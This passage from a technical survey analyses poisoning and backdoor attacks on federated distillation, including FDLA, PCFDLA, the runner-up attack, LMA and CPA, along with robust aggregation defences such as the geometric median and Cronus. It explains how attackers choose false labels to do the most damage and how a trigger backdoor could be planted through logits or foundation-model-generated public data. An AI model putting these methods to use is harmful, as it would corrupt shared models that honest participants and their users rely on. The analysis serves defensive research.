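| SIA | 0.40 | 4.50 | dog | 0.410 | 0.451 | dog |

Five of the seven attacks change the label when the server averages raw logits, but only the two that put nearly all the probability on the runner-up do so when it averages probabilities. A low logit counts against a class, so a malicious client can lower cat's average without promoting any particular class. This is why the random swap and the shuffle both produce the label "dog", although the first promotes ship and the second promotes truck. A probability cannot fall below zero, so the most an attacker can do to cat is assign it zero probability.

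FDLA fails on probabilities because it only rearranges the attacker's own confidence. It gives the false top class 0.586, while SIA gives it 1. For this photograph, FDLA would need about 39% of the clients to be malicious and SIA about 27%. SecondMax leaves the attacker's top class in place, so it cannot overturn a label on which the attackers and the honest average agree. It can only make the student less certain, or change the label on inputs where the models already disagree.

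In the descriptions of FDLA and PCFDLA, clients send softmax outputs, which are probabilities. FDLA reorders a probability vector, so its messages remain valid, but PCFDLA's messages contain the negative value −S. Roux and colleagues restrict Byzantine clients to the probability simplex, which rules out such vectors. If a server averages them with honest probabilities, the runner-up class wins whenever the honest margin is below 2αS/(1−α). With 20% attackers and S = 1, that limit is 0.5, twice what any valid vector can achieve. With S = 2 it rises to 1, which covers practically every input. Some of PCFDLA's strength may therefore come from the server not checking that messages are valid probabilities.

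### What the 2024 experiments found

| Source | Attacks | Datasets | Clients | Malicious | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Random swap, SecondMax | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 10, 15 or 20 | 50% | Logits |
| Tang and colleagues | FDLA | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10–30% | Softmax outputs |
| *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* | PCFDLA, FDLA again | SVHN, CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 | 50 | 10–30% | Softmax outputs; attackers send ±S |
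| Yu and colleagues | Shuffle and scale | MNIST | Not stated | 10–30% | Raw logits |
| Dhasade and colleagues | Logit flipping, SIA | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, AG-News | 10, 17 or 25 | 18–30% | Probabilities, with no training on the result |

Tang and colleagues tested FDLA on the original federated distillation scheme and on FedCache, in which the server caches clients' outputs. They compared it with attacks that send random numbers between 0 and 1 or vectors of zeros. The table shows the average test accuracy of all 50 clients, in per cent, when 30% of them were malicious. The last column shows what that average would be if the honest clients lost no accuracy and the attackers' own models dropped to 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes.

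| System and data | No attack | Random numbers | Zeros | FDLA | If only the attackers' models failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scheme, SVHN | 78.71 | 59.90 | 55.36 | 58.20 | 58.1 |
| FedCache, SVHN | 46.35 | 36.91 | 36.33 | 34.43 | 35.4 |
| Original scheme, CIFAR-10 | 52.53 | 40.72 | 41.20 | 39.60 | 39.8 |
| FedCache, CIFAR-10 | 52.87 | 39.29 | 40.25 | 38.60 | 40.0 |

FDLA appears to lower the average by 12 to 20 points, but the calculated column is within 1.5 points of the measured one in every row. The average includes the attackers, so the figures don't show that any honest client was harmed. Including the attackers would also explain why sending zeros lowered the average about as much as reordering the ranking. Tang and colleagues did find one sign that the attack influenced predictions. For cat pictures, the models answered "cat" 1.09 times as often as "dog" before the attack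 and 1.02 times as often afterwards.

In its later PCFDLA paper, the same team recorded the victims' accuracy separately. The team attributes FDLA's weakness to attackers learning from their own false answers and losing the ability to recognise the right ones. FDLA had little effect in the paper's main tests, lowering accuracy by about three points at most. With 30% attackers in the original scheme on CIFAR-10, average accuracy over all clients was 56.96%, compared with 56.08% without an attack, and the victims reached 57.82%. Unlike in the first paper, the average over all clients hardly fell, so the attackers' models must have kept working. The baselines also differ. With 50 clients and the same setting for uneven data, the unattacked original scheme reached 78.71% on SVHN in the first paper and 66.51% in the second.

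PCFDLA did far more damage. The table gives results with 30% attackers. The paper reports averages over all clients and over the victims, and the attackers' average can be calculated from these two.

| System and data | No attack | All clients | Victims | Attackers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scheme, SVHN | 66.51 | 40.11 | 43.78 | 31.5 |
| Original scheme, CIFAR-10 | 56.08 | 39.69 | 41.15 | 36.3 |
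| Original scheme, CINIC-10 | 53.15 | 31.22 | 32.07 | 29.2 |
| FedCache, SVHN | 44.27 | 26.57 | 26.94 | 25.7 |
| FedCache, CIFAR-10 | 52.98 | 26.89 | 24.91 | 31.5 |
| FedCache, CINIC-10 | 46.67 | 27.76 | 27.96 | 27.3 |

The attack clearly harmed honest clients here, with victims losing between 15 and 28 points. The attackers ended up with worse models than their victims in five of the six cases, presumably because they trained on the combined predictions that they had helped to spoil. The paper presents PCFDLA as working without harming the attacker's own model, since it changes only what a malicious client uploads. To keep a good model, an attacker would also have to ignore the combined predictions.

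Fewer attackers usually did less damage. On CIFAR-10 in the original scheme, average accuracy across all clients fell to 52.59% with 10% attackers and 43.97% with 20%. SVHN was an exception, with 33.37% under 20% attackers and 40.11% under 30%, so individual results could easily be off by several points. A larger S made the attack stronger. On SVHN with FedCache and 20% attackers, accuracy fell by about 14 points with 10 clients, about 13 points with 200, and about 20 points when clients ran different architectures.

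The paper also claims that PCFDLA is stealthy because the attackers' models look similar to the victims' models when projected onto a few dimensions. But a server in federated distillation receives messages, not models. A PCFDLA message contains only two values, S and −S, a pattern no honest classifier would produce for image after image. The attack would be easy to spot unless the attackers added some variation.

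Yu and colleagues designed their shuffle to destroy information about which classes resemble each other. They argue that reversing the signs of a logit vector is a poor attack because it preserves this information. If a model gives four classes the scores (0.9, 0.8, −0.9, −0.8), the reversed vector still shows that the first two classes are alike and so are the last two. To compare attacks, they computed the distances between the scores in each vector before and after tampering, and their own attack changed these distances most. That is weak evidence, because they built the shuffle to disrupt these relations. The measure also ignores η, since multiplying a whole vector by a constant leaves the relative distances unchanged.

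Their training experiments used 65,000 handwritten digits as private data, 4,000 as the public dataset and 1,000 for testing, over ten rounds. Their curves show that with 30% attackers, accuracy fell substantially in FedMD and DS-FL, and the shuffle did more harm than mislabelled training data or the addition of a large vector limited to the same range of values. DS-FL withstood 10% and 20% attackers, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its entropy reduction, in which the server sharpens the average so that the leading class dominates the label. Sharpening should suppress the attackers' contribution as long as the correct class leads, but reinforce it once a false class takes over.

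FedDF lost the least accuracy. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its server-side distillation and the softmax it applies to the logits, but the result is hard to interpret because FedDF clients upload whole models and so have no logit vector to shuffle.

Chen and colleagues ran the most extreme test, with half the clients malicious and i.i.d. data. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of FedMD and FedDF, which average without filtering, fell over the rounds under both the random swap and SecondMax. In the cat photograph example, a random swap can succeed at this scale even if each attacker picks its own random class. On average, about 28% of the clients are then enough to push cat below dog in averaged logits, while it would take about 64% in averaged probabilities. An even split leaves no honest majority, so these results are weak evidence about smaller groups of attackers.

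### The runner-up attack when predictions are used

The 2025 tests by Dhasade and colleagues covered logit flipping and the runner-up attack, but not SecondMax, FDLA or the shuffle. They applied the attacks at inference, when any change of the top class is immediately an error and clients do no further training on true labels that could correct it. The main experiments used 17 clients, four of them malicious, with moderately uneven data and five repetitions. The models ranged from a small network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 to pre-trained transformers that the clients adapted to CIFAR-100 and to AG-News, a collection of news articles. With plain averaging, accuracy in per cent was as follows.

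| Data | Logit flipping | SIA, attacker's own runner-up | SIA, aggregate's runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.4 | 59.8 | 42.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.8 | 72.8 | 56.0 |
| AG-News | 84.5 | 81.4 | 72.6 |

Logit flipping seems nearly harmless, since going from three flippers to four changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points. SIA did more harm, and knowing the aggregate's runner-up class let it lower accuracy by another 17 points on both image datasets and 9 on AG-News. Attackers that rely on their own models choose different classes for the same input, which splits their votes. Votes also split when attackers use different attacks. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 73.1% when each of the four attackers used a different attack and 56.0% when all four voted for the aggregate's runner-up.

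Under the same conditions, two attacks by Roux and colleagues that promote an unlikely or dissimilar class left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 58.7% and 55.6%, while the runner-up attack left it at 42.7%. This is what one would expect if a vote for a nearer class changes the answer more often. It is unclear which attack is worse during training, because a student learns from the whole averaged vector and a far-fetched label may mislead it more.

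An attack that searched numerically for the most damaging probability vectors was stronger than SIA in these tests, reducing CIFAR-10 accuracy to 24.6%. One possible reason is that SIA picks its target, the second-highest class, from the aggregate of all 17 clients' honest predictions. The four attackers don't submit their honest predictions, and the second-highest class among the other 13 clients may be different.

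Uneven data helped the attackers. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap between logit flipping and the white-box runner-up attack was 19.4 points with the least uneven of three data splits, 22.7 with the middle one and 30.6 with the most uneven. Uneven data produces smaller margins, so the same four votes overturn more answers.

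## Attacks that pick the most harmful false class

Promoting the runner-up class takes the fewest attackers, but it only moves the averaged label towards a class that honest clients already give some probability. Roux and colleagues instead propose two attacks on FedDistill in which the attackers look at the honest predictions and compute the false class furthest from them. The Loss Maximization Attack (LMA) measures distance with the server's training loss, and the Class Prior Attack (CPA) uses knowledge of which classes resemble each other.

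### The Loss Maximization Attack

For each public input x, the colluding attackers choose their mean prediction Ȳ_B to solve

$$\max_{\bar Y_B(x)\,\in\,\Delta_c}\ \mathcal L\Big((1-\alpha)\,\bar Y_H(x)+\alpha\,\bar Y_B(x),\ \bar Y_H(x)\Big)$$

Here Δ_c is the probability simplex for c classes, and L is the loss that the server minimises in training. The first argument of L is the corrupted label, and the second is the honest average that the server should have used. The attackers look for the valid vote that maximises the loss between the two.

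The attackers can solve this problem without a numerical search by comparing c candidates, the vectors that put probability 1 on a single class. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex functions of Ȳ_B, so the loss at a weighted average of several vectors never exceeds the weighted average of their losses. Every prediction in the simplex is a weighted average of these single-class vectors, so at least one of them gives a loss at least as high. The attackers can therefore reach the maximum loss by all voting for the same class.

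To find the best corner, write y for the honest average and suppose that every attacker votes for class j. With cross-entropy the loss becomes

$$-\sum_i y_i\log\big((1-\alpha)\,y_i\big)\;-\;y_j\log\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,y_j}\right)$$

The sum doesn't depend on j. The last term subtracts an amount that grows with y_j, so the attackers minimize that amount by choosing the class with the smallest honest probability. LMA consists of finding that class and giving it probability 1.

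Squared error gives the same answer with a shorter derivation. The loss is α²/2 times the squared distance between y and the attackers' vote. The squared distance from y to the corner for class j is ‖y‖² + 1 − 2y_j, which is largest when y_j is smallest. The printed proof ends this case with the most probable class, evidently by mistake, since the lemma is about the least probable one.

Take the honest average (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and ship, with nine attackers out of 20.

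| All attackers vote for | Averaged label | Cross-entropy against the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.802 |
| Cat | (0.835, 0.11, 0.055) | 0.858 |
| Dog | (0.385, 0.56, 0.055) | 1.074 |
| Ship | (0.385, 0.11, 0.505) | 1.178 |

LMA picks ship. Even a vote for cat raises the loss a little, because the label then puts more probability on cat than the honest clients do.

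The choice doesn't depend on α, which limits the method. With seven attackers out of 20, only a vote for dog would overturn this label, but attackers using LMA still vote for ship, because LMA maximises the loss on the label regardless of which class ranks first. It also treats each input and each round separately. The attackers want the set of labels that produces the worst trained model, and a high loss on each label is only a proxy for that.

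Small groups of attackers do little damage by this measure. In the example, one attacker out of 20 who votes for ship raises the loss by 0.009, while nine raise it by 0.376, about 42 times as much. This agrees with Roux and colleagues' experiments, in which LMA, CPA and random labels all had little effect on accuracy when α was small.

With ten or more classes, LMA's choice can also become nearly arbitrary. Suppose the honest clients give truck a probability of 0.01 and plane 0.001. At α = 0.45, the deduction is 0.044 for truck and 0.007 for plane, so the loss is nearly the same for either class. A small error in the honest models could reverse the order, and two similar cat pictures could receive different false labels.

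### The Class Prior Attack

CPA avoids this instability by fixing the false class in advance for each true class. It starts from a c × c matrix C that records how similar the classes are. Roux and colleagues obtain the matrix by running a pretrained model on the public dataset and computing the covariance of its predictions:

$$C=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{pub}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{pub}}}\big(Y(x)-\bar Y\big)\big(Y(x)-\bar Y\big)^{\top}$$

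Y(x) is the pretrained model's probability vector for input x, and Ȳ here is the mean of these vectors over the whole public dataset. The entry for two classes is higher when the model tends to assign probability to both on the same images, as it would for cats and dogs.

Suppose a dataset has three images, for which the pretrained model predicts cat, dog and ship probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Each class then has a mean probability of one third. For cat and dog, the products of the two probabilities are 0.14, 0.14 and 0.01. Their mean is 0.097, and subtracting the product of the class means, 0.111, gives a covariance of −0.014. For cat and ship, the products are 0.07, 0.02 and 0.08, and the covariance is −0.054. Both are negative because each image's probabilities must sum to 1, but ship's is lower, so ship is less similar to cat than dog is.

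To attack a public input, CPA takes the top class i of the honest average and solves

$$\min_{y\,\in\,\Delta_c}\ y^{\top}C_i$$

where C_i is the column of C that belongs to class i. The expression is linear in y, so a corner of the simplex is again optimal, and the attackers put probability 1 on the class with the smallest entry in the column. For anything that the honest clients call a cat, they vote for ship.

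LMA and CPA often pick the same false class, but not for unusual images. If the honest average for a photograph of a cat on a boat is 0.6 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.3 for ship, attackers using LMA vote for dog, the least likely class for this image, while those using CPA vote for ship, as they do for every other cat. Once the attackers have the matrix, they can carry out CPA with a lookup table that lists one false class for each class.

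The matrix's quality depends on the probabilities the pretrained model gives to classes other than its top one. If the model always put probability 1 on one class, the matrix would not show which classes are similar, because with ten equally common classes every off-diagonal entry would be −0.01. Uneven class sizes also distort the matrix, since the formula subtracts the product of two classes' mean probabilities and can make a very common class appear less similar to the others than it is.

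Roux and colleagues acknowledge that assuming access to a pretrained model is unrealistic. They use one to estimate the most that CPA could achieve, and suggest two substitutes. The attackers could use the server's model from earlier rounds, which FedDistill sends to every client anyway, or build the matrix from what they already know about the classes. The second may be easier than the caveat implies. CPA needs only one dissimilar class for each class, and a person could write that table by hand for ten everyday classes. It would be harder for a hundred classes, or for medical images that only specialists can interpret.

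### Accuracy with nine attackers out of 20

Roux and colleagues tested both attacks against plain averaging, with the random-label attack as the baseline. The table gives final test accuracy in per cent. Clothing1M contains about a million clothing photographs from the web, in 14 classes.

| Data | Network | No attack | Random labels | LMA | CPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 76.9 | 54.6 | 45.9 |
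| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.7 | 84.6 | 73.4 | 68.4 |
| Clothing1M | ResNet-50 | 69.0 | 69.4 | 40.3 | 33.7 |

On CIFAR-100, with a larger network, LMA reduced accuracy from 66.8% to 41.8%.

In all four cases the attackers had 45% of the vote and used valid probability vectors. Random labels lowered accuracy by at most about three points, and not at all on Clothing1M, while LMA lowered it by 14 to 29 points. The difference comes from the choice of false class. Random labels likely cancel out over many similar pictures, whereas CPA gives all those pictures the same false label, so the network learns the error. LMA falls in between because its false class depends on the image but can vary among similar ones.

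CPA did more damage than LMA in every row. On CINIC-10, the gap of 8.7 points is far larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the gap is five points, but accuracy under LMA has a standard deviation of 8.6. Roux and colleagues ran each experiment with two random seeds, so the two LMA runs must have ended at least 12 points apart, and the ranking on CIFAR-10 could reverse with more runs.

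The Clothing1M figures are less reliable. They come from an appendix table whose two dataset headings are swapped, as a comparison with the CIFAR-10 results in the main text shows. The table's CPA row is also identical to its row for a disguised version of LMA. One of the two rows is probably a copying error, so 33.7% may not be CPA's result.

The relative loss of accuracy was smallest on the dataset where honest training worked best. LMA removed 16% of the original accuracy on CIFAR-10, 32% on CINIC-10, 37% on CIFAR-100 and 42% on Clothing1M. That would fit the margin condition, since more accurate honest models should have more margins that are too large for the attackers to overcome. Four datasets with three different networks can't establish the pattern, but the results suggest that attackers would do proportionally more harm to a federation that already struggles with its task.

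### Why CPA does more harm in the early rounds

Roux and colleagues also tracked accuracy on CIFAR-10 from round to round. Accuracy ended at similar levels under both attacks, but CPA reduced it more in the first rounds. They attribute this to CPA's use of a fixed similarity matrix that is accurate from the start, whereas LMA depends on the probabilities that honest clients assign, which are imprecise early on even without an attack.

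Roux and colleagues hold back 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for validation and divide the rest among 20 clients. Before the first exchange, each client therefore trains a network from scratch on only 2,375 images, or fewer than 240 per class. Such a network may often predict the right class, but it has little basis for deciding whether a cat looks less like a truck or less like a plane. LMA relies on that ranking of unlikely classes, so its false labels in the first rounds should be scattered, like the random labels that FedDistill withstands. CPA needs only the honest clients' top class, which is the most reliable part of their predictions.

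A realistic version of CPA would therefore lose its early advantage if the attacker built the matrix from the server's model, because the attacker would have nothing useful in the first round and only a rough matrix in the second. A matrix built from prior knowledge would keep that advantage.

The advantage matters more when training is short. After ten rounds, LMA had largely caught up on CIFAR-10. In a deployment that can run only two or three rounds, an attack that works from the beginning would be considerably more dangerous.

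### From general damage to a chosen mistake

The damage from LMA and CPA is easy to notice. Anyone with a few hundred correctly labelled test images would see that a model's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 46%, even without knowing which clients caused it. A narrower attack would be harder to notice. For example, an attacker could apply CPA's rule only to cats and copy the honest average for everything else. On a test set with ten equally common classes, this would lower accuracy by about ten points at most, because it would affect only the cats.

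A backdoor is narrower still. It makes the model assign a class chosen by the attacker to any image that contains a trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner. The model behaves normally on other images. *DBA*, a 2020 paper on federated learning with shared parameters, describes the usual method, in which the attacker adds the trigger to part of the training data. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so accuracy on them does not reveal the backdoor.

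Where clients share parameters, a backdoor attacker can train a backdoored model and submit it. In federated distillation, the attacker can submit only predictions, for public inputs that it didn't choose and that normally contain no trigger. Yu and colleagues use false predictions to lower accuracy in general, but an attacker could also use them more selectively. To plant a backdoor, it would have to teach a student to react to a trigger that the student never sees during distillation.

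As a simplified example, suppose some public images have a slightly bright upper corner. Four attackers out of 20 clients vote for ship with probability 1 on those images and send honest predictions for all others. If the honest average for a cat picture in this group is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with cat first and ship last, the averaged label becomes (0.56, 0.16, 0.28). Cat is still the top class, so a check of the top class would not detect the attack. But the odds of ship against cat have risen from 1:7 to 1:2, a factor of 3.5, and the student can fit that rise only by using the bright corner.

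If the student's raw scores change linearly with brightness, the attacker can take an ordinary cat picture and make its corner three times as bright as the corners in the public images. This multiplies the odds of ship against cat by 3.5³, or about 43, so the model predicts "ship" with a probability of 0.83. Twenty per cent of the clients have thus planted a backdoor without changing the top class of this label. The trigger is an exaggerated form of a feature already in the public images.

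Real networks are nonlinear, and honest clients' private photographs include correctly labelled cats with bright corners, which would weaken the association. The attacker therefore needs a pattern to which the student responds strongly, and is more likely to find one by optimisation than by choosing a coloured square. The example also assumes that the attacker sends a separate prediction for each public input. If clients instead send one averaged vector per class, the attacker cannot single out images with a particular feature.

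The task is much easier if the public inputs themselves contain the trigger. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) examines this route. The server generates a synthetic public dataset with a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, and the dataset turns out to be contaminated. The attack then proceeds without any malicious client:

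1. Each client first trains on the public dataset, which puts the backdoor into its model.
2. It then trains on its private data, which are usually too few to remove the backdoor.
3. The clients' combined logits on triggered inputs lean towards the target class, because every client has learned the same association.
4. Each client trains to match the combined logits, which strengthens the backdoor in every round.

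Averaging does not help in this case because there is no honest majority on the triggered inputs. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds a similar weakness in distillation between a single teacher and student, where poisoned distillation data can give the student a backdoor even when the teacher is clean. Checking the clients is therefore not enough without also checking the source of the public dataset.

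### A backdoor sent through logits

*Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Knowledge Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2026) describes FD-DBA, an attack in which malicious clients plant a backdoor by manipulating the logits they send. The paper presents it as the first backdoor attack designed specifically for federated distillation.

According to the abstract, FD-DBA has two stages. The first, a "local distillation-based backdoor injection module", simulates on the attacker's side how backdoor knowledge passes from one model to another. The main difficulty of the attack is that the backdoor must survive when another model learns from the outputs of the attacker's model. The simulation would let the attacker keep only the backdoor knowledge that survives distillation.

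In the second stage, the attacker uses "distributed optimized triggers" to compromise the global model. "Optimized" suggests that the attacker searches for its triggers, as the bright-corner example would require. "Distributed" recalls *DBA*, which splits one trigger pattern into parts and has each malicious client train on a different part. *DBA* found that its split triggers were more persistent and harder to notice than a single trigger shared by all attackers.

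The abstract reports high attack success rates on both i.i.d. and non-i.i.d. data, whether clients use the same architecture or different ones. It also reports that the attack preserves accuracy on clean inputs and withstands robust aggregation. It gives no figures for these results and does not specify the datasets or the number of clients.

The most important missing figure is the fraction of attackers. Nine attackers out of 20 clients could outvote many honest labels, so a high success rate would be unsurprising. The same rate with one attacker out of 20 would show that FedDistill's resistance to small groups of attackers doesn't extend to backdoors. The abstract also doesn't specify whether the triggers ever appear in the public inputs. If they do, the attacker needs some control over the public dataset as well as its own clients, which is a stronger assumption about the data than LMA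 or CPA makes.

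## Defences that combine the predictions for each input robustly

A plain average gives every client the same influence, however implausible its prediction. With this average, nine colluding clients out of 20 cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 46%. The most direct repair is to replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, which limits the influence of outliers. For each public input, the server applies the rule to the clients' predictions and stores the result as the label. The rest of the training stays the same.

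### Why short vectors make robust rules affordable

Several of these rules come from robust statistics or from work on FedAVG, where they combine whole parameter vectors. Some need a covariance matrix, which has d × d entries for vectors of length d. That is 100 entries for a prediction over ten classes, but about 10¹⁴ entries, or several hundred terabytes, for the eleven million parameters of a ResNet-18.

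In federated distillation the server solves a separate aggregation problem for each public input, but each problem is small. Roux and colleagues timed the geometric median, described below, at 0.15 seconds per round for 100,000 images with ten classes and 0.77 seconds for a million images with 14 classes. Training the networks takes far longer than this aggregation.

Short vectors also help statistically. The filtering rule in Cronus has an error bound that does not depend on the vector length d if the number of clients is at least some constant multiple of (d/α) log d, where α is the attackers' share. Chang and colleagues calculate that parameter vectors would need between 100,000 and a million times as many clients as predictions do. They conclude that Cronus has tight guarantees even with a dozen participants, which is doubtful because ten classes and α = 0.45 would require about 51 clients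 multiplied by the unspecified constant.

### Why coordinate-wise rules can return an invalid prediction

The simplest robust rules treat each class separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of the clients' probabilities for each class. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values for each class and averages the rest. With either rule, the combined probabilities may not sum to 1. Roux and colleagues give an example with three predictions, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1). Their coordinate-wise median is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1), which sums to 0.9. With three clients and f = 1, the trimmed mean gives the same vector.

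Dividing by the sum gives (0.778, 0.111, 0.111), a valid prediction with the same top class. A server that trains with cross-entropy doesn't need this step. The loss −Σ y_k log q_k is smallest when the student's prediction q equals the rescaled label, so the student learns the rescaled vector either way, and without rescaling the input gets nine tenths of the normal weight. Roux and colleagues conclude that coordinate-wise rules cannot aggregate predictions and leave these rules out of their experiments, but this conclusion seems too strong.

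Rescaling does not make the label reliable, though. Suppose three clients disagree and send (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). The median is 0.05 for every class, and rescaling turns each into one third. If the first client instead sends (0.9, 0.06, 0.04), the median becomes (0.05, 0.06, 0.05) and the rescaled label becomes (0.3125, 0.375, 0.3125). Changing two of one client's probabilities by 0.01 therefore raises the rescaled probability of dog, the second class, by 0.042, while it would raise the plain average by only 0.003. The medians have a small sum when clients disagree, so rescaling amplifies small manipulations on the inputs that are easiest to attack.

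### The geometric median

The geometric median treats each prediction as a point and looks for the valid prediction with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\mathrm{GM}(Y_1,\dots,Y_N)=\arg\min_{y\in\Delta_c}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Y_i-y\rVert_2$$

The geometric median minimises the sum of distances to the clients' predictions, whereas the mean minimises the sum of squared distances. A prediction pulls on the mean in proportion to its distance, but every prediction pulls on the geometric median with equal strength, and the median is the point where these pulls balance. An attacker therefore gains nothing by moving its prediction farther away in the same direction. The geometric median also always lies in the convex hull of the predictions, so it needs no rescaling.

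If eleven honest clients all send (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and nine attackers all send (0, 0, 1), the geometric median is exactly (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), because more than half of the predictions are identical. The plain average would rank the third class, ship, first. Honest clients rarely agree this closely, and the protection weakens as their predictions spread out.

### Cronus: filtering along the direction of greatest variation

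Attackers who want to move an average without sending obvious outliers have to stay fairly close to the honest predictions and all err in the same direction, or their errors cancel. That shared error increases the variation along one direction. Cronus looks for this direction and discards the predictions that lie farthest out along it:

1. Compute the mean Ȳ of the predictions and their covariance matrix, (1/N) Σ_i (Y_i − Ȳ)(Y_i − Ȳ)ᵀ.
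2. Find the matrix's leading eigenvector v, the direction along which the predictions vary most.
3. Score each client by its distance from the mean along that direction, |v · (Y_i − Ȳ)|.
4. Remove the quarter of the predictions with the highest scores.
5. Recompute the mean, matrix and eigenvector from the remaining 75%, and remove the highest scores until half of the original predictions are left.
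6. Average that half.

Chang and colleagues took the method from earlier work in robust statistics. The version with the proven bound removes predictions beyond a random threshold and stops once the largest variance along any direction is 9 or less. Probabilities have a variance of at most 0.5 along any direction, so without rescaling the algorithm would stop at once and return the plain mean. In their experiments, Chang and colleagues used a simpler filter that the proof does not cover. It removes a fixed share, α/2, in each of two passes, which is about a quarter each time when almost half the clients are malicious.

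In the example with eleven identical honest predictions, the filter removes all nine attackers. They are farther from the mean than the honest clients, so the first pass removes five of them, and the second removes the other four and one honest client.

A more realistic case has two classes and eleven honest clients that give cat the probabilities 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.8, 0.75, 0.7, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.35. Every attacker gives cat probability 0. With two classes, the geometric median is the ordinary median, which can be any value between the two middle ones when the number of clients is even.

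| Attackers | Honest mean for cat | Plain mean | Geometric median | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 16 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 9 of 20 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.08 |

With five attackers, Cronus almost exactly recovers the honest mean. With nine, it does much worse than no defence. The attackers pull the mean down to 0.40, so the most confident honest clients are farther from it than the attackers are. The first pass removes four honest clients and one attacker, and the second removes five more honest clients, so eight of the ten remaining predictions come from attackers. The geometric median doesn't fail this way, but it falls among the predictions of the least confident honest clients and gives the wrong top class, as the plain mean does.

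### How Cronus did in its own tests

Chang and colleagues tested Cronus in 2019 with just under half the clients malicious. They used four attacks:

- Label flipping: the malicious clients train on data that they have all mislabelled in the same way.
- PAF: the attackers add an arbitrarily large vector to the honest mean.
- LIE, short for "little is enough": they shift every coordinate of the honest mean by a small multiple of its standard deviation.
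- OFOM: one attacker sends a vector far from the others and a second sends the average that results, which defeats rules that trust clients close to the average.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. "Alone" means that each client trained only on its own data. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

| Data | Malicious clients | Alone | Cronus, no attack | Cronus, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
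| SVHN | 31 of 63 | 87.5 | 91.1 | 89.8 |
| MNIST | 27 of 55 | 92.8 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Purchase | 15 of 31 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 of 31 | 66.8 | 80.1 | 78.0 |

The losses are between 1.3 and 2.1 points, although the paper's discussion of the results gives the loss on CIFAR-10 as 4.8. Label flipping was the strongest attack on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where LIE was the strongest. On SVHN and MNIST, clients that ignored the collaboration would have come within about two points of the accuracy under attack, so those two results provide little evidence about the filter. The results on Purchase and CIFAR-10 are much better evidence, because clients still gained more than eleven points from a collaboration in which almost half the members were attackers.

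The attacks were weak by later standards. PAF, LIE and OFOM were designed to manipulate model parameters, and a server that checks for valid probabilities would reject PAF's very large values. None of the four attacks used the most harmful false class for each input.

### The two rules against random labels, LMA and CPA

Roux and colleagues ran that harder test in FedDistill, with nine attackers among 20 clients. They compared the rules under random labels, LMA (which votes for the class to which the honest clients assign the lowest probability) and CPA (which votes for the class least similar to the honest clients' top class). The table shows final accuracy in per cent, with the accuracy for plain averaging and only honest clients beside each dataset's name.

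| Data | Attack | Plain mean | Geometric median | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 (80.2) | Random labels | 76.9 | 79.3 | 76.6 |
| | LMA | 54.6 | 75.0 | 71.1 |
| | CPA | 45.9 | 71.2 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (87.7) | Random labels | 84.6 | 85.4 | 84.7 |
| | LMA | 73.4 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| | CPA | 68.4 | 78.4 | 74.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (66.8) | LMA | 41.8 | 51.3 | 44.6 |
| Clothing1M (69.0) | LMA | 40.3 | 58.3 | 61.4 |

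On the two ten-class image datasets, the geometric median reduced the accuracy loss from LMA and CPA by more than half. Cronus did the same on CINIC-10, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced the loss by only about half for LMA and a third for CPA. On CINIC-10, CPA lowered accuracy by 34 points under plain averaging, 9 under the geometric median and 14 under Cronus. A 9-point loss is still large, and the geometric median's result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.2 over two runs.

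Cronus did worse than the geometric median in seven of the eight rows. Roux and colleagues suspect that its rule for choosing which clients to remove is the cause, since their own defence also uses the leading eigenvector and does better. The two-class example shows one way the rule can fail. LMA and CPA attackers all send the same vector for an input, so they form a tight cluster, while the honest predictions scatter around them. Once the cluster has pulled the mean close enough to itself, the filter starts to remove honest clients.

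CIFAR-100 was the hardest case for both rules. Cronus gained less than three points over plain averaging, which is within the variation between runs. With 100 classes, the covariance matrix has 10,000 entries but is estimated from only 20 clients, so its leading eigenvector may reflect chance differences among honest clients as much as the attack. Clothing1M was the exception to the ranking, with Cronus three points ahead under LMA.

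### What the rules cost when nobody attacks

A rule that discards half the predictions also discards honest ones. Roux and colleagues do not report either rule's accuracy without attackers, although they describe Cronus's performance in that setting as bad. The geometric median probably loses little accuracy on i.i.d. data without attackers, since it reached 79.3% on CINIC-10 with nine random-label attackers, only 0.9 points below the honest baseline.

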